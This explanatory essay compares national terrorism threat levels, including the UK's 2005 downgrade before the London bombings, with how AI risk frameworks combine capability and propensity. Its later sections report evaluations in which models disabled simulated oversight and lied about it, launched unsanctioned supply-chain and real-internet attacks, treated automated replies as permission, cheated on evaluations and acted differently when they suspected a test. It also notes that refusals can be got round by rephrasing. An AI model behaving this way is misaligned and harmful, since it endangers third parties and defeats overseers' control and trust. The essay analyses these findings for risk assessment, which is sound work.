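| Moderate | Some capability, and an attack would fit the group's general intent; or capability, but circumstances qualify the intent | Possible |
| Substantial | Capability, and an attack is within current intent | One that "might well be mounted" |
| Severe (general) | Established capability and current intent | Likely |
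| Severe (defined) | The same, with some information on the nature of the threat | Likely |
| Critical | Established capability, and active planning for an attack within two weeks | Expected imminently |

These definitions work more like taking the lower of the two ratings than multiplying them. A group with an established capability but little intent is "low", and more weapons wouldn't raise its rating. Only "moderate" allows some trade-off, since a group can reach it with either a weaker capability and an intent that fits, or a full capability and a qualified intent.

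The top of the scale also depends on what analysts know. A plot can move from "severe (general)" to "severe (defined)" because analysts learn more about it, even if the plotters have changed nothing.

### Why JTAC lowered the level in May 2005

JTAC raised the national level to severe (general) in November 2003, when it had credible intelligence of a planned attack. The authorities broke up that plot, but JTAC kept the level there through 2004 because of signs of other plots. By November 2004 it knew of no current credible plot, though it thought some people under investigation were probably planning an attack.

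By May 2005 investigators had followed up those leads and discounted them. Officials also believed that the previous year's disruptions had reduced terrorists' capability. MI5's director general, Eliza Manningham-Buller, later acknowledged that this belief was wrong. On 26 May JTAC lowered the level to substantial, writing in its summary that no group had "both the current intent AND the capability" for an attack on Britain. On 7 July four men bombed three underground trains and a bus, killing 52 people and themselves.

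Read literally, the definitions called for an even lower level, probably "moderate". "Substantial" required a group with both the capability and a current intent to attack, and JTAC had just said that there was no such group. The committee noticed this and explained that JTAC had seen too much worrying activity to go lower. Six weeks before the bombings, the analysts had overridden their own definitions to set a more cautious level.

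Lowering the level changed very little in practice. JTAC also set levels for separate sectors, and the one for land transport, which included the Underground, was already at substantial and stayed there. Government departments decided on security measures using another system, of "alert states", which took into account the threat, a site's vulnerability and the damage an attack might do. Those are the three factors in the DHS formula, combined by judgment. No alert state changed in May, and the transport companies weren't told of the new national level. The committee concluded that the reduction was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attacks, but it questioned the usefulness of a level that could change with so little effect.

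### What went wrong

The bombers were a threat under the rule that a threat needs both capability and intent, since they had both by July. But JTAC had applied the rule only to the groups it knew of, so it could conclude only that no known group had both. The summary made the much stronger claim that no group had both. This is an example of Vandepeer's general objection to the model, that analysts can apply it to an actor only after somebody has identified that actor.

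Suppose there are 100 small, unidentified groups, each with a 0.5% chance of carrying out an attack within a year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. That figure would stay the same even if investigators ruled out an attack by every group they knew about.

In June 2005 another British body, the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of agency heads and senior officials, judged that there would probably be a successful attack in the UK within five years and that Western states could not be confident of spotting the preparations. If "probably" means just over 50% and the risk is constant, the chance of an attack in any particular six weeks is about 1.6%. So both bodies could have been right on the evidence they had, because an attack was likely eventually but nothing pointed to one that summer.

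JTAC did acknowledge in its full report that there might be plots it did not know about, and it said in the summary that an attack might come without warning. When the document leaked to *The New York Times*, most of the coverage left out that caveat and focused on the sentence about capability and intent.

MI5 had also come across two of the bombers, Mohammed Siddeque Khan and Shazad Tanweer, before the attacks. In 2004 its officers watched them at meetings with people already under investigation. Intelligence suggested that those present were interested in training and fighting in Pakistan, and in defrauding banks. MI5 therefore had some evidence of intent, but of intent directed at a different target. Detainees abroad had also described a man, under a false name, who turned out to be Khan. MI5 showed a poor photograph of him to one detainee, who didn't recognise him. As far as MI5 could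 tell from its records, it never showed the photograph to the detainee who identified Khan after the attacks.

By then MI5 had around 800 primary targets in the UK, compared with about 250 in 2001, and it could cover only some of them. The committee found the decision not to pursue Khan and Tanweer understandable, though it thought different choices might have improved the chances of preventing the attacks. It reviewed the case again after the men whose plot MI5 had been investigating in 2004 were convicted. Its second report, *Review of the Intelligence on the London Terrorist Attacks* (2009), was no more critical, and the Huddersfield Examiner quotes its members as saying they "cannot criticise" the decisions.

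The word "current" was also a problem. The bombers made their explosive with household equipment and materials anyone could buy, and they needed no great expertise. Manningham-Buller told the committee that the attacks showed how quickly people could become extremists. If a group can acquire both the means and the will in a few months, a finding that nobody has both today can be out of date before the next quarterly review.

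The committee wanted threat levels to show the limits of intelligence in a standard way. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, objected that it was "very, very difficult" to build a system that prompts action on the basis of intelligence nobody has. The committee partly agreed, since a level that always reflected the worst case would do little to help anyone decide where to put guards. It proposed stating, alongside the level, how much of the threat the analysts could see. In its May 2005 report on the railways, JTAC found no suggestion of a "current tangible threat" to them but did not say how much of the threat it could see. It began including that statement in its reports in September.

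The committee also asked the government to be more open, and since August 2006 it has published the national level, using a shorter scale that describes how likely an attack is. This solves part of the problem, because analysts can now call an attack "likely" to allow for groups they haven't found. The old definitions required them to say that some group had the capability and the intent.

### Australia's better-than-even chance

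The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) uses five levels, which Victoria Police's *National Terrorism Threat Advisory System* lists as not expected, possible, probable, expected and certain. The Australian government used to explain "probable" by saying that individuals or groups had both the intent and the capability to carry out an attack. When ASIO lowered the level to "possible" in 2022, its director-general, Mike Burgess, said it was investigating fewer extremists with the intent and capability to attack in Australia.

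He raised the level again in August 2024, to "probable", and this time gave a number. ASIO's *National Terrorism Threat Level* defines "probable" as a greater than 50% chance of "an onshore attack or attack planning in the next twelve months".

The words "or attack planning" make the definition easy to meet. If plots arise at random at a steady rate, an average of one every 17 months gives a 50% chance of at least one in a year. Burgess said in June 2026 that ASIO had foiled 31 major plots since 2014, according to Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026). That is about two and a half a year, which gives a chance of about 92%. The plots were probably not evenly spread, so the chance may have been below 50% in some quiet years, but it was well above 50% in an average year.

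The level was already "probable" when gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025, killing 16 people. Burgess argued in his June speech that "probable" now understated the danger, but he couldn't raise the level because the next one, "expected", applies only when ASIO has intelligence about a specific attack, and it had none.

The lower part of the scale therefore measures probability, while the upper part depends on evidence of a particular plot. A 55% chance and a 95% chance both count as "probable" unless ASIO has found the plotters. Cox found the same range compression in risk matrices. Tony Burke, the minister responsible, made the same complaint about the missing level in November 2026. Head Topics' *Burke Signals Backpacker Policy Changes as Government Prepares New Terror Alert System* reports that the government was close to deciding on a replacement.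 In December the level was still "probable", according to Israel National News' *One year since Hanukkah massacre*.

ASIO still uses the older pairing. In an assessment for Jewish organisations that month, it said that Iran had "demonstrated the capability and intent" to orchestrate violence against Jewish interests in Australia. It seems sensible to assess a known actor such as Iran by capability and intent, and to use a probability for a whole country, where the next attacker may be somebody ASIO has never heard of.

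Burgess also said that radicalised individuals were moving to "low-capability attacks with little or no warning", and that even a "vast army" of officers might not find somebody radicalised online. Nearly every adult is capable of an attack that needs only a knife or a car, so capability hardly distinguishes one suspect from another, and the assessment depends almost entirely on intent.

### Colours, numbers and bulletins

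In March 2002, the United States introduced a five-colour scale running from green to red. President George W. Bush directed officials to consider how credible, well corroborated and specific their information was, and how grave the consequences might be. They were to combine these factors by qualitative assessment rather than by calculation. Unlike the British levels, the colours were meant to reflect the harm an attack might do as well as its probability.

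The national colour never went below yellow, the middle of the scale, so the public learned nothing from the bottom two colours. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. The department instead issues alerts or bulletins about particular dangers, each with an expiry date. British levels have no expiry date, and an official who wants to lower one has to take responsibility for saying that the threat has fallen.

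The Netherlands keeps a standing threat level and publishes a written summary of the reasons for it. The summary can show whether the reason was a known group or a general worry, which the number alone can't. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn's *Threat Barometer* reviews the first ten years of these assessments, from 2005 to 2015. In December 2023, the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator raised the level from three to four, out of five.

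### Signs of intent and capability

A police officer deciding whether to investigate one person needs something more specific than a national threat level. In *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability*, Schuurman and Eijkman (2015) looked for behaviour that reveals attackers in seven cases of home-grown jihadist groups and individuals in three Western countries between 2004 and 2007. They divided the run-up to an attack into seven phases and found many possible indicators of intent or capability spread across them.

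Some evidence suggests such signs are common. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability*, Schuurman's own account of the project, cites work by Strom and colleagues on foiled terrorist plots in the United States from 1999 to 2009. Over 80% of these plots came to light because police or members of the public had noticed something suspicious. Schuurman also mentions a group of highly capable right-wing extremists who couldn't resist telling others what they had done. However, the 80% covers only foiled plots, and plotters who gave nothing away were more likely to succeed and so be missing from the figures.

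Seven cases of people involved in terrorism also can't show how often harmless people behave in the same ways. Suppose 10 of 2,000 suspects are planning an attack, and a certain sign appears in 80% of planners and 5% of the rest. The sign picks out 8 planners and about 100 others. That is too many mistakes to justify arresting everyone who shows it, but it cuts the list from 2,000 to about 108 and keeps 8 of the 10 planners. Schuurman and Eijkman's claims are similarly limited. They call the research exploratory, don't say that the indicators cause or prove anything, and recommend using them in combination within an existing investigation.

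Later work has focused on what suspects do. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that prevention becomes less accurate when officials equate extremist beliefs with extremist actions. It reviews two assessment tools based on behavioural warning signs, TRAP-18 and LATERAN-IT, and finds them promising. Hostile opinions are therefore weak evidence that someone will attempt an attack.

### Do the levels predict attacks?

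The best-known changes in threat level give little evidence that the levels predict attacks. The 2005 London bombings came six weeks after a reduction, and several increases have come just after attacks. Britain raised its level to severe in November 2021, after a bombing outside a Liverpool hospital and the murder of the MP David Amess, and lowered it three months later. An increase made after an attack can't warn anyone of that attack, but it can still be a good forecast if one attack makes others more likely.

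A handful of cases proves little either way, and a proper test would be difficult. Nobody can score "highly likely" for accuracy without knowing what percentage it stands for. Australia's "greater than fifty per cent" is easier to score in principle, but ASIO is often the only body that knows whether anyone was planning an attack.

Raising the level may also prevent the attacks it predicts. Suppose analysts raise the level when the chance of an attack in the next six months is 80%, and the extra policing that follows cuts the chance to 40%. If the chance is also 40% when the level is lower, attacks will be equally common at both levels. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that the levels were worthless, even though the analysts had judged the danger correctly.

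## Do AI risk frameworks multiply capability by propensity?

The main AI risk frameworks do not multiply capability by propensity. Propensity, the field's usual substitute for intent, means how often an AI system behaves in a given way when it has the opportunity, under stated conditions. The European Union's code of practice lists capability and propensity as separate sources of risk, and an international scientific report treats both as necessary for people to lose control of an AI system. AI companies mostly set thresholds for capability and consider propensity later, when they argue that a capable model is unlikely to do harm.

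### Whose intent?

When someone misuses an AI model, the intent is theirs and the model adds to their capability. Suppose 100 of a model's users would each try to make a biological weapon in a given year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If the model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.1, although nobody's aims have changed. If another 100 people try because the task is now easier, it rises to 0.2.

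A developer can do little about those people's aims, but it can control which capabilities they get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use, and safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the previous pair, Fable 5 had these safeguards and Mythos 5 did not, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. In the formula's terms, the safeguards on Fable reduce the capability available to users whose intent is unknown, while restricting access to Mythos selects users whose intent is probably harmless.

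The model's behaviour matters in misuse too, because a user can't draw on a capability if the model refuses the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, notes that users can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one answer.

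When an AI system's behaviour is misaligned, both the ability and the tendency to do harm come from the system itself. The report describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about what they had done.

### Why "propensity" and not "intent"?

Researchers can count how often a system does something without deciding whether it wants anything. The International AI Safety Report takes this approach by defining deception and other relevant capabilities in terms of a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. It defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend.

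*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes propensities as "how often and why" AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. "How often" fits the chain rule well, since it can be the probability that a system uses a capability, given that it has that capability, but "why" brings back something like intent.

The reason a model behaves in a certain way affects how far the measured rate of that behaviour can be trusted. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each test measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. No study scored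 highly on generalising to real use. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but the researchers rated it only "weakly plausible". One doubt was whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

Suppose two systems each disable a monitor in 2% of tests. The first reacts to a phrase that appears in the test prompts but that real users never type, so its rate in use would be close to zero. The second pursues a goal and acts when it judges that nobody is watching, so its rate in use could be far above 2%. Multiplying each system's capability by 0.02 would overstate the risk from the first and could understate the risk from the second.

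Uuk and colleagues still advise regulators to prioritise behavioural tests of deception over systems' self-reports, because a system that describes itself correctly may only be repeating memorised text.

### Lists in the EU Code, conditions in the International Report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

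The Code's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources", such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. The capabilities include evading oversight and carrying out cyberattacks, and the propensities include resisting changes to the model's goals. The third list includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious people, so the Code separates the intent of people who might misuse a model from the tendencies of the model itself.

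The Code defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Multiplying capability by propensity doesn't fit this definition, because neither factor could then create risk alone. The definition suits the Code's wider list of propensities, which includes unreliability, because a model that invents medical facts can hurt people even if it has none of the capabilities the Code lists.

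Companies that sign the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. One of the Code's examples, the matrix entry "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high", uses a multiplication sign, but only to pair two ratings, neither of which is capability or propensity. The Code leaves companies to decide how to get from the three lists to a probability.

The International AI Safety Report lists three factors that a loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The fact that all three are necessary doesn't imply that they should be multiplied, and the same is true of capability and intent.

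The report also cites early evidence suggesting that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviours that their training rewards by mistake. If capability and propensity rise together across models, multiplying their averages will understate the average risk.

### Capability thresholds as gates

Companies' own frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments, which require the company to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The table shows the International AI Safety Report's summaries of three of them, with dates from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

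| Framework | Risks covered | What the gates require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" capability requires safeguards and security controls. "Critical" capability halts further development until these meet a stricter standard. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations under assessment | Higher safety levels require stricter standards for deployment and security. |
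| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Misuse, machine-learning research, misalignment | Early-warning tests have alert thresholds linked to capability levels. |

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 with a policy built around regular risk reports, but it still judges models against capability thresholds in its 2026 system cards. Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment, which is a matter of propensity, but its test still depends on what a model can do. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the company has committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control".

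This resembles worst-case planning, which sets intent to 1. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the split between capability and propensity, Shevlane and colleagues distinguished tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm from tests of whether it would tend to. Like worst-case planners, they suggested a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous when its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm if the model were misused or misaligned.

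Their work was a research proposal. By early 2026, the International AI Safety Report listed frameworks from twelve developers, and the EU Code had included capability and propensity in its guidance for complying with a law. Both documents also treat the setting in which people use a model as a separate factor. Propensity has become harder to test because models now regularly recognize evaluation prompts as tests and may behave differently when they do.

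The EU Code's security rules contain a particularly clear capability gate. The Code does not require a company to protect a model against theft if anybody can download a more capable one. A thief's intentions make no difference, because the thief could get a better model for free.

Some companies also assume the worst about capability. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treats that model as having passed every threshold it treated earlier models as passing.

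But the comparison with worst-case planning has limits, because judgments about intent influence which thresholds companies write. Companies have thresholds for biological weapons because they think somebody might want to build one. Propensity can also be part of a threshold under the EU Code, which requires companies to define risk tiers by capability but says the tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A company could, for example, set a tier for models that can work unsupervised for a week and that disable monitoring in more than one test in a thousand.

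The main objection to worst-case planning is also weaker for AI frameworks. The objection is that such planning can divert a limited budget from defending against a likely attacker to defending against an unlikely one. But AI companies use a threshold to decide whether a model needs a safeguard, and they can usually apply the same safeguard to all their models. The larger drawback is for harmless users, such as a biologist whose legitimate question the model refuses.

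Gates also hide differences between models on the same side of a threshold, much as risk matrices do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could substantially help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Someone told only that the model was below that threshold would not learn that it could help such attackers.

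Developers could still estimate risk numerically after a model passes a gate, but few frameworks require this. The International AI Safety Report notes that the frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Cohere comes closer than most to the usual risk formula by rating the likelihood and severity of harm, but these factors are not capability and propensity.

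### How Anthropic argues that a capable model is safe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers propensity as well as capability. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also considers covert capabilities, which would help a model act without people noticing.

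This argument holds under any rule in which risk rises with capability and propensity, whether or not the rule multiplies them. If Opus 5 is no higher than Fable 5 on either factor, and people use the two in the same settings, Opus 5 poses no greater risk. The EU Code allows similar reasoning. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if its capability scores are no higher than those of an accepted reference model, and there are no new kinds of risk scenario or known differences in capability, propensity or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

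However, any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. The comparison also can't settle cases in which the new model is more capable but better behaved. If capability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while propensity falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the product falls from 0.0008 to 0.0006. But if propensity falls only to 0.0015, the product rises to 0.0009. These two propensities differ by one case in 2,000, which a few hundred tests could not reliably detect. A developer releasing its most capable model yet can easily face this problem.

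Verbal ratings don't resolve it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The label "very low" evidently covers a range of risks, and a reader can't tell how wide that range is.

In an earlier risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes the case without relying on a comparison. The report covers sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible", partly because Anthropic thinks the model lacks dangerous goals and partly because Anthropic thinks its ability to deceive is limited.

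Evidence about a model's propensity depends on its capability, so multiplying the two as if they were independent can mislead. A model that is bad at deception will find it hard to hide dangerous goals during tests. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 5% chance of having such goals, and that a harmless model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%, but if it is a skilled deceiver and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

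Suppose the same skill raises a dangerous model's chance of doing serious harm undetected from 5% to 50%. The product then rises nearly ninetyfold, from about 0.026% to 2.3%. An assessor who updated the capability figure but kept the old estimate of the model's goals would expect only a tenfold rise. Both of Anthropic's reasons would therefore weaken if a later model were better at deception, even if it passed the same tests.

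### Has anyone written out the product?

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 come closer to the formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives symbols to capability, autonomy, external access and misalignment, among other factors. But it says that putting such properties on a scale from 0 to 1 would give "a schematic normalization, not a shared empirical scale", and it assigns no probabilities to existential outcomes. It also defines a gap between AI and the means of controlling it:

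gap = capability of AI − capability of control.

Unlike a product, this subtraction requires both capabilities to be in a common unit.

Uuk and colleagues assess their eight properties separately and do not model how they combine. They use "plausibility" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability, so multiplying "weakly plausible" deception by "weakly plausible" self-preservation would have no clear meaning. Their evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025, which are now at least a generation old.

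*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, offers a way to reduce the risk despite uncertainty about capabilities and propensities. Uuk and colleagues describe its analysis as concentrating on a system's permissions, affordances and deployment context. The chain rule helps explain why this can work. If a system has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the access it would need to cause a loss of control, the chance that it causes one can't exceed 1 in 1,000, whatever its capability and propensity. But any limit on the chance of access has to account for the system's capabilities, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may obtain access that nobody gave it.

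## Can measured AI propensities be multiplied into a risk estimate?

A measured propensity can go into a risk estimate if the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the AI system. The calculation is the chain rule with a count in front:

expected harmful successes = opportunities × propensity per opportunity × success rate given an attempt.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, 100,000 times a year. If the agent tries something harmful in one run in 1,000 and a fifth of those attempts succeed, the company should expect 20 successful harmful attempts a year (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.2).

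If 1,000 tests showed no bad behaviour, the propensity could still be as high as 0.003 under the rule of three, and the estimate could be as high as 60 successes a year. The company would need 60,000 tests with no bad behaviour to lower that limit to one success a year.

The success rate is harder to measure because only tests in which the model attempts the attack give evidence of it. If the true propensity is 0.001, the company needs about 100,000 tests to see 100 attempts. It will usually have to take the success rate from a different test, in which researchers tell the model to carry out the attack. Those attempts may not resemble the ones the model would make unprompted.

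### Giving every model the same capability

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, set out to measure what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities. They took the idea from how people judge each other, by intent as well as capability. Their benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself without human oversight). They paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, to make 5,874 tasks.

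In every task the model has a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. The instructions say that either would complete the task, forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool then returns an error every time. If the model doesn't switch, it receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

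Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. Newer models have since replaced both, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

The design separates propensity from capability well, because the harmful tool works for any model that calls it. But the score depends on the safe tool never working. Suppose that in 1% of the company's 100,000 runs, the safe method fails just as persistently and somebody keeps pressing for a result. A propensity of 0.79 then applies to only 1,000 runs and gives 790 attempts, rather than the 79,000 it would give if applied to all 100,000.

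The risk also depends on the number of messages. If 79% of runs end with the harmful tool and each of the twelve messages is equally likely to trigger that choice, the chance per message is about 12%, since 1 − 0.878¹² ≈ 0.79. A user who gave up after two messages would see the harmful choice in about 23% of runs.

### Attack rates that already include skill

Other published rates mix willingness with skill. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI put OpenAI's models into simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, which did not include the internet.

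The researchers counted how often a model, without being asked, turned to a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the real target uses. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage of such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI counted a run as reaching that stage when the model delivered malicious code to the software's simulated maintainer, whether the maintainer accepted it or blocked it. The 29.2% therefore reflects both the model's decision to attack and its skill at researching a target, writing the code and setting up a false identity.

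An analyst who multiplied 29.2% by a capability score would count that skill twice. The result would also depend on which score she chose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports scores of 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. The first would leave the rate at 29.2%, and the second would cut it to 15.2%. She needs the maintainers' acceptance rate instead. If real maintainers accepted 10% of such contributions, 2.9% of runs would end in a successful attack.

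Capability scores can also reflect propensity. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model solves a challenge by breaking the rules, its score measures willingness to cheat as well as skill. Multiplying that score by a propensity could count the willingness twice.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes similar behaviour on the real internet. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The table gives each model's rate, calculated from the report's counts.

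| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall 8% doesn't describe any individual model. The number of attempts also depends on how an analyst counts them. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they could be counted as 19 attempts, 10 runs, or one campaign and a few minor episodes.

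The success rate is even less certain. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But even ten independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, and AISI adds that several attempts nearly succeeded.

The software developer Simon Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the 8% to ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents still overstepped when they had correct instructions, though most runs under these permissive conditions went as intended.

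### What a weak model can't show

GPT-5.5's rate of zero in the September tests has at least two possible explanations. It may have been unwilling to attack outsiders, or it may have lacked the skill to get that far.

The difference matters when a company uses results from an old model to forecast the behaviour of a new one. Suppose both models take a harmful route in 30% of the runs in which they find one. If the old model finds a route in 1% of runs and the new model in 90%, their measured propensities will be 0.3% and 27%, although their willingness is the same. A company that kept the old 0.3% and updated only the success rate would estimate the risk at a ninetieth of its true value.

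Skill can vary greatly between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had built the network with strong defences and no planned way in.

Sehwag and colleagues found in PropensityBench that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity, but AISI found higher attack rates in each newer OpenAI model it tested. The two findings are compatible because PropensityBench gives every model a working harmful tool, while the models in AISI's tests had to find and carry out an attack themselves.

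### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured propensity may not apply outside testing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found signs of such suspicion in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found that, in about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

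We can't use these percentages to make a simple correction, because the error depends on which tests the model suspects. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 2% of other runs. If it suspects 41% of tests at random, its measured rate is 0.59 × 2%, or about 1.2%, which is too low by a factor of 1.7. But it may be best at recognising the tests that offer a real temptation to misbehave. If it recognises 99% of those, its measured rate on them is 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of 100.

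Suspicion can also push the rate up. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may partly explain why its rate was higher than the older models' rates. They are cautious about taking its explanations at face value. It once called a string of characters fake for being one character short, when the string was the correct length, and in some runs it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

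### Prompts, people and length of task

A small change in the instructions can greatly alter a propensity. AISI took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had overstepped most often in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs that reached the last stage of an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Over 100,000 runs, those rates would produce 52,000 and about 8,200 attacks reaching that stage. Both figures are too high for a typical task, because AISI chose scenarios that had already produced the behaviour.

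The rate also depends on whether a person is present. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented many of these attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so a supervisor who only answered questions could not have stopped it.

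A different test can reverse the order of two models. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. AISI found Astra the worse of the two. Each result may be right for its own scenarios, but a company choosing between the models would get opposite answers.

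Longer tasks give a model more chances to misbehave. Suppose a company measures a propensity of 0.001 in tests that last 20 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, it is about 0.00005 per step. In a task of 2,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful attempt is 1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Agents already work on very long tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra's median run against AISI's defended network took 42.6 hours. AISI's supply-chain tests stopped after 200 turns, and Souly and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an earlier stage.

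### When copies of a model fail together

Copies of one model share the same parameters, so a prompt that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. This changes how the successes are spread over time, but the company's expected number of successes is still 20, because averages add up whether or not the runs are independent.

If the runs are independent, the company will usually see between about 11 and 29 successes a year. Suppose instead that its agents are harmless in normal years, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes every copy attempt something harmful in a tenth of its runs. The average propensity is still 0.001 and the expected number of successes is still 20. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no successes, and in the other year there are about 2,000. However many tests the company ran before the update, it would find no harmful attempts.

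Whether this is worse depends on the harm. A company that could pay for 20 small incidents a year might not survive 2,000 at once. But if a single success would be a disaster, independent runs make a disaster almost certain every year, while the shared fault causes one only once a century on average.

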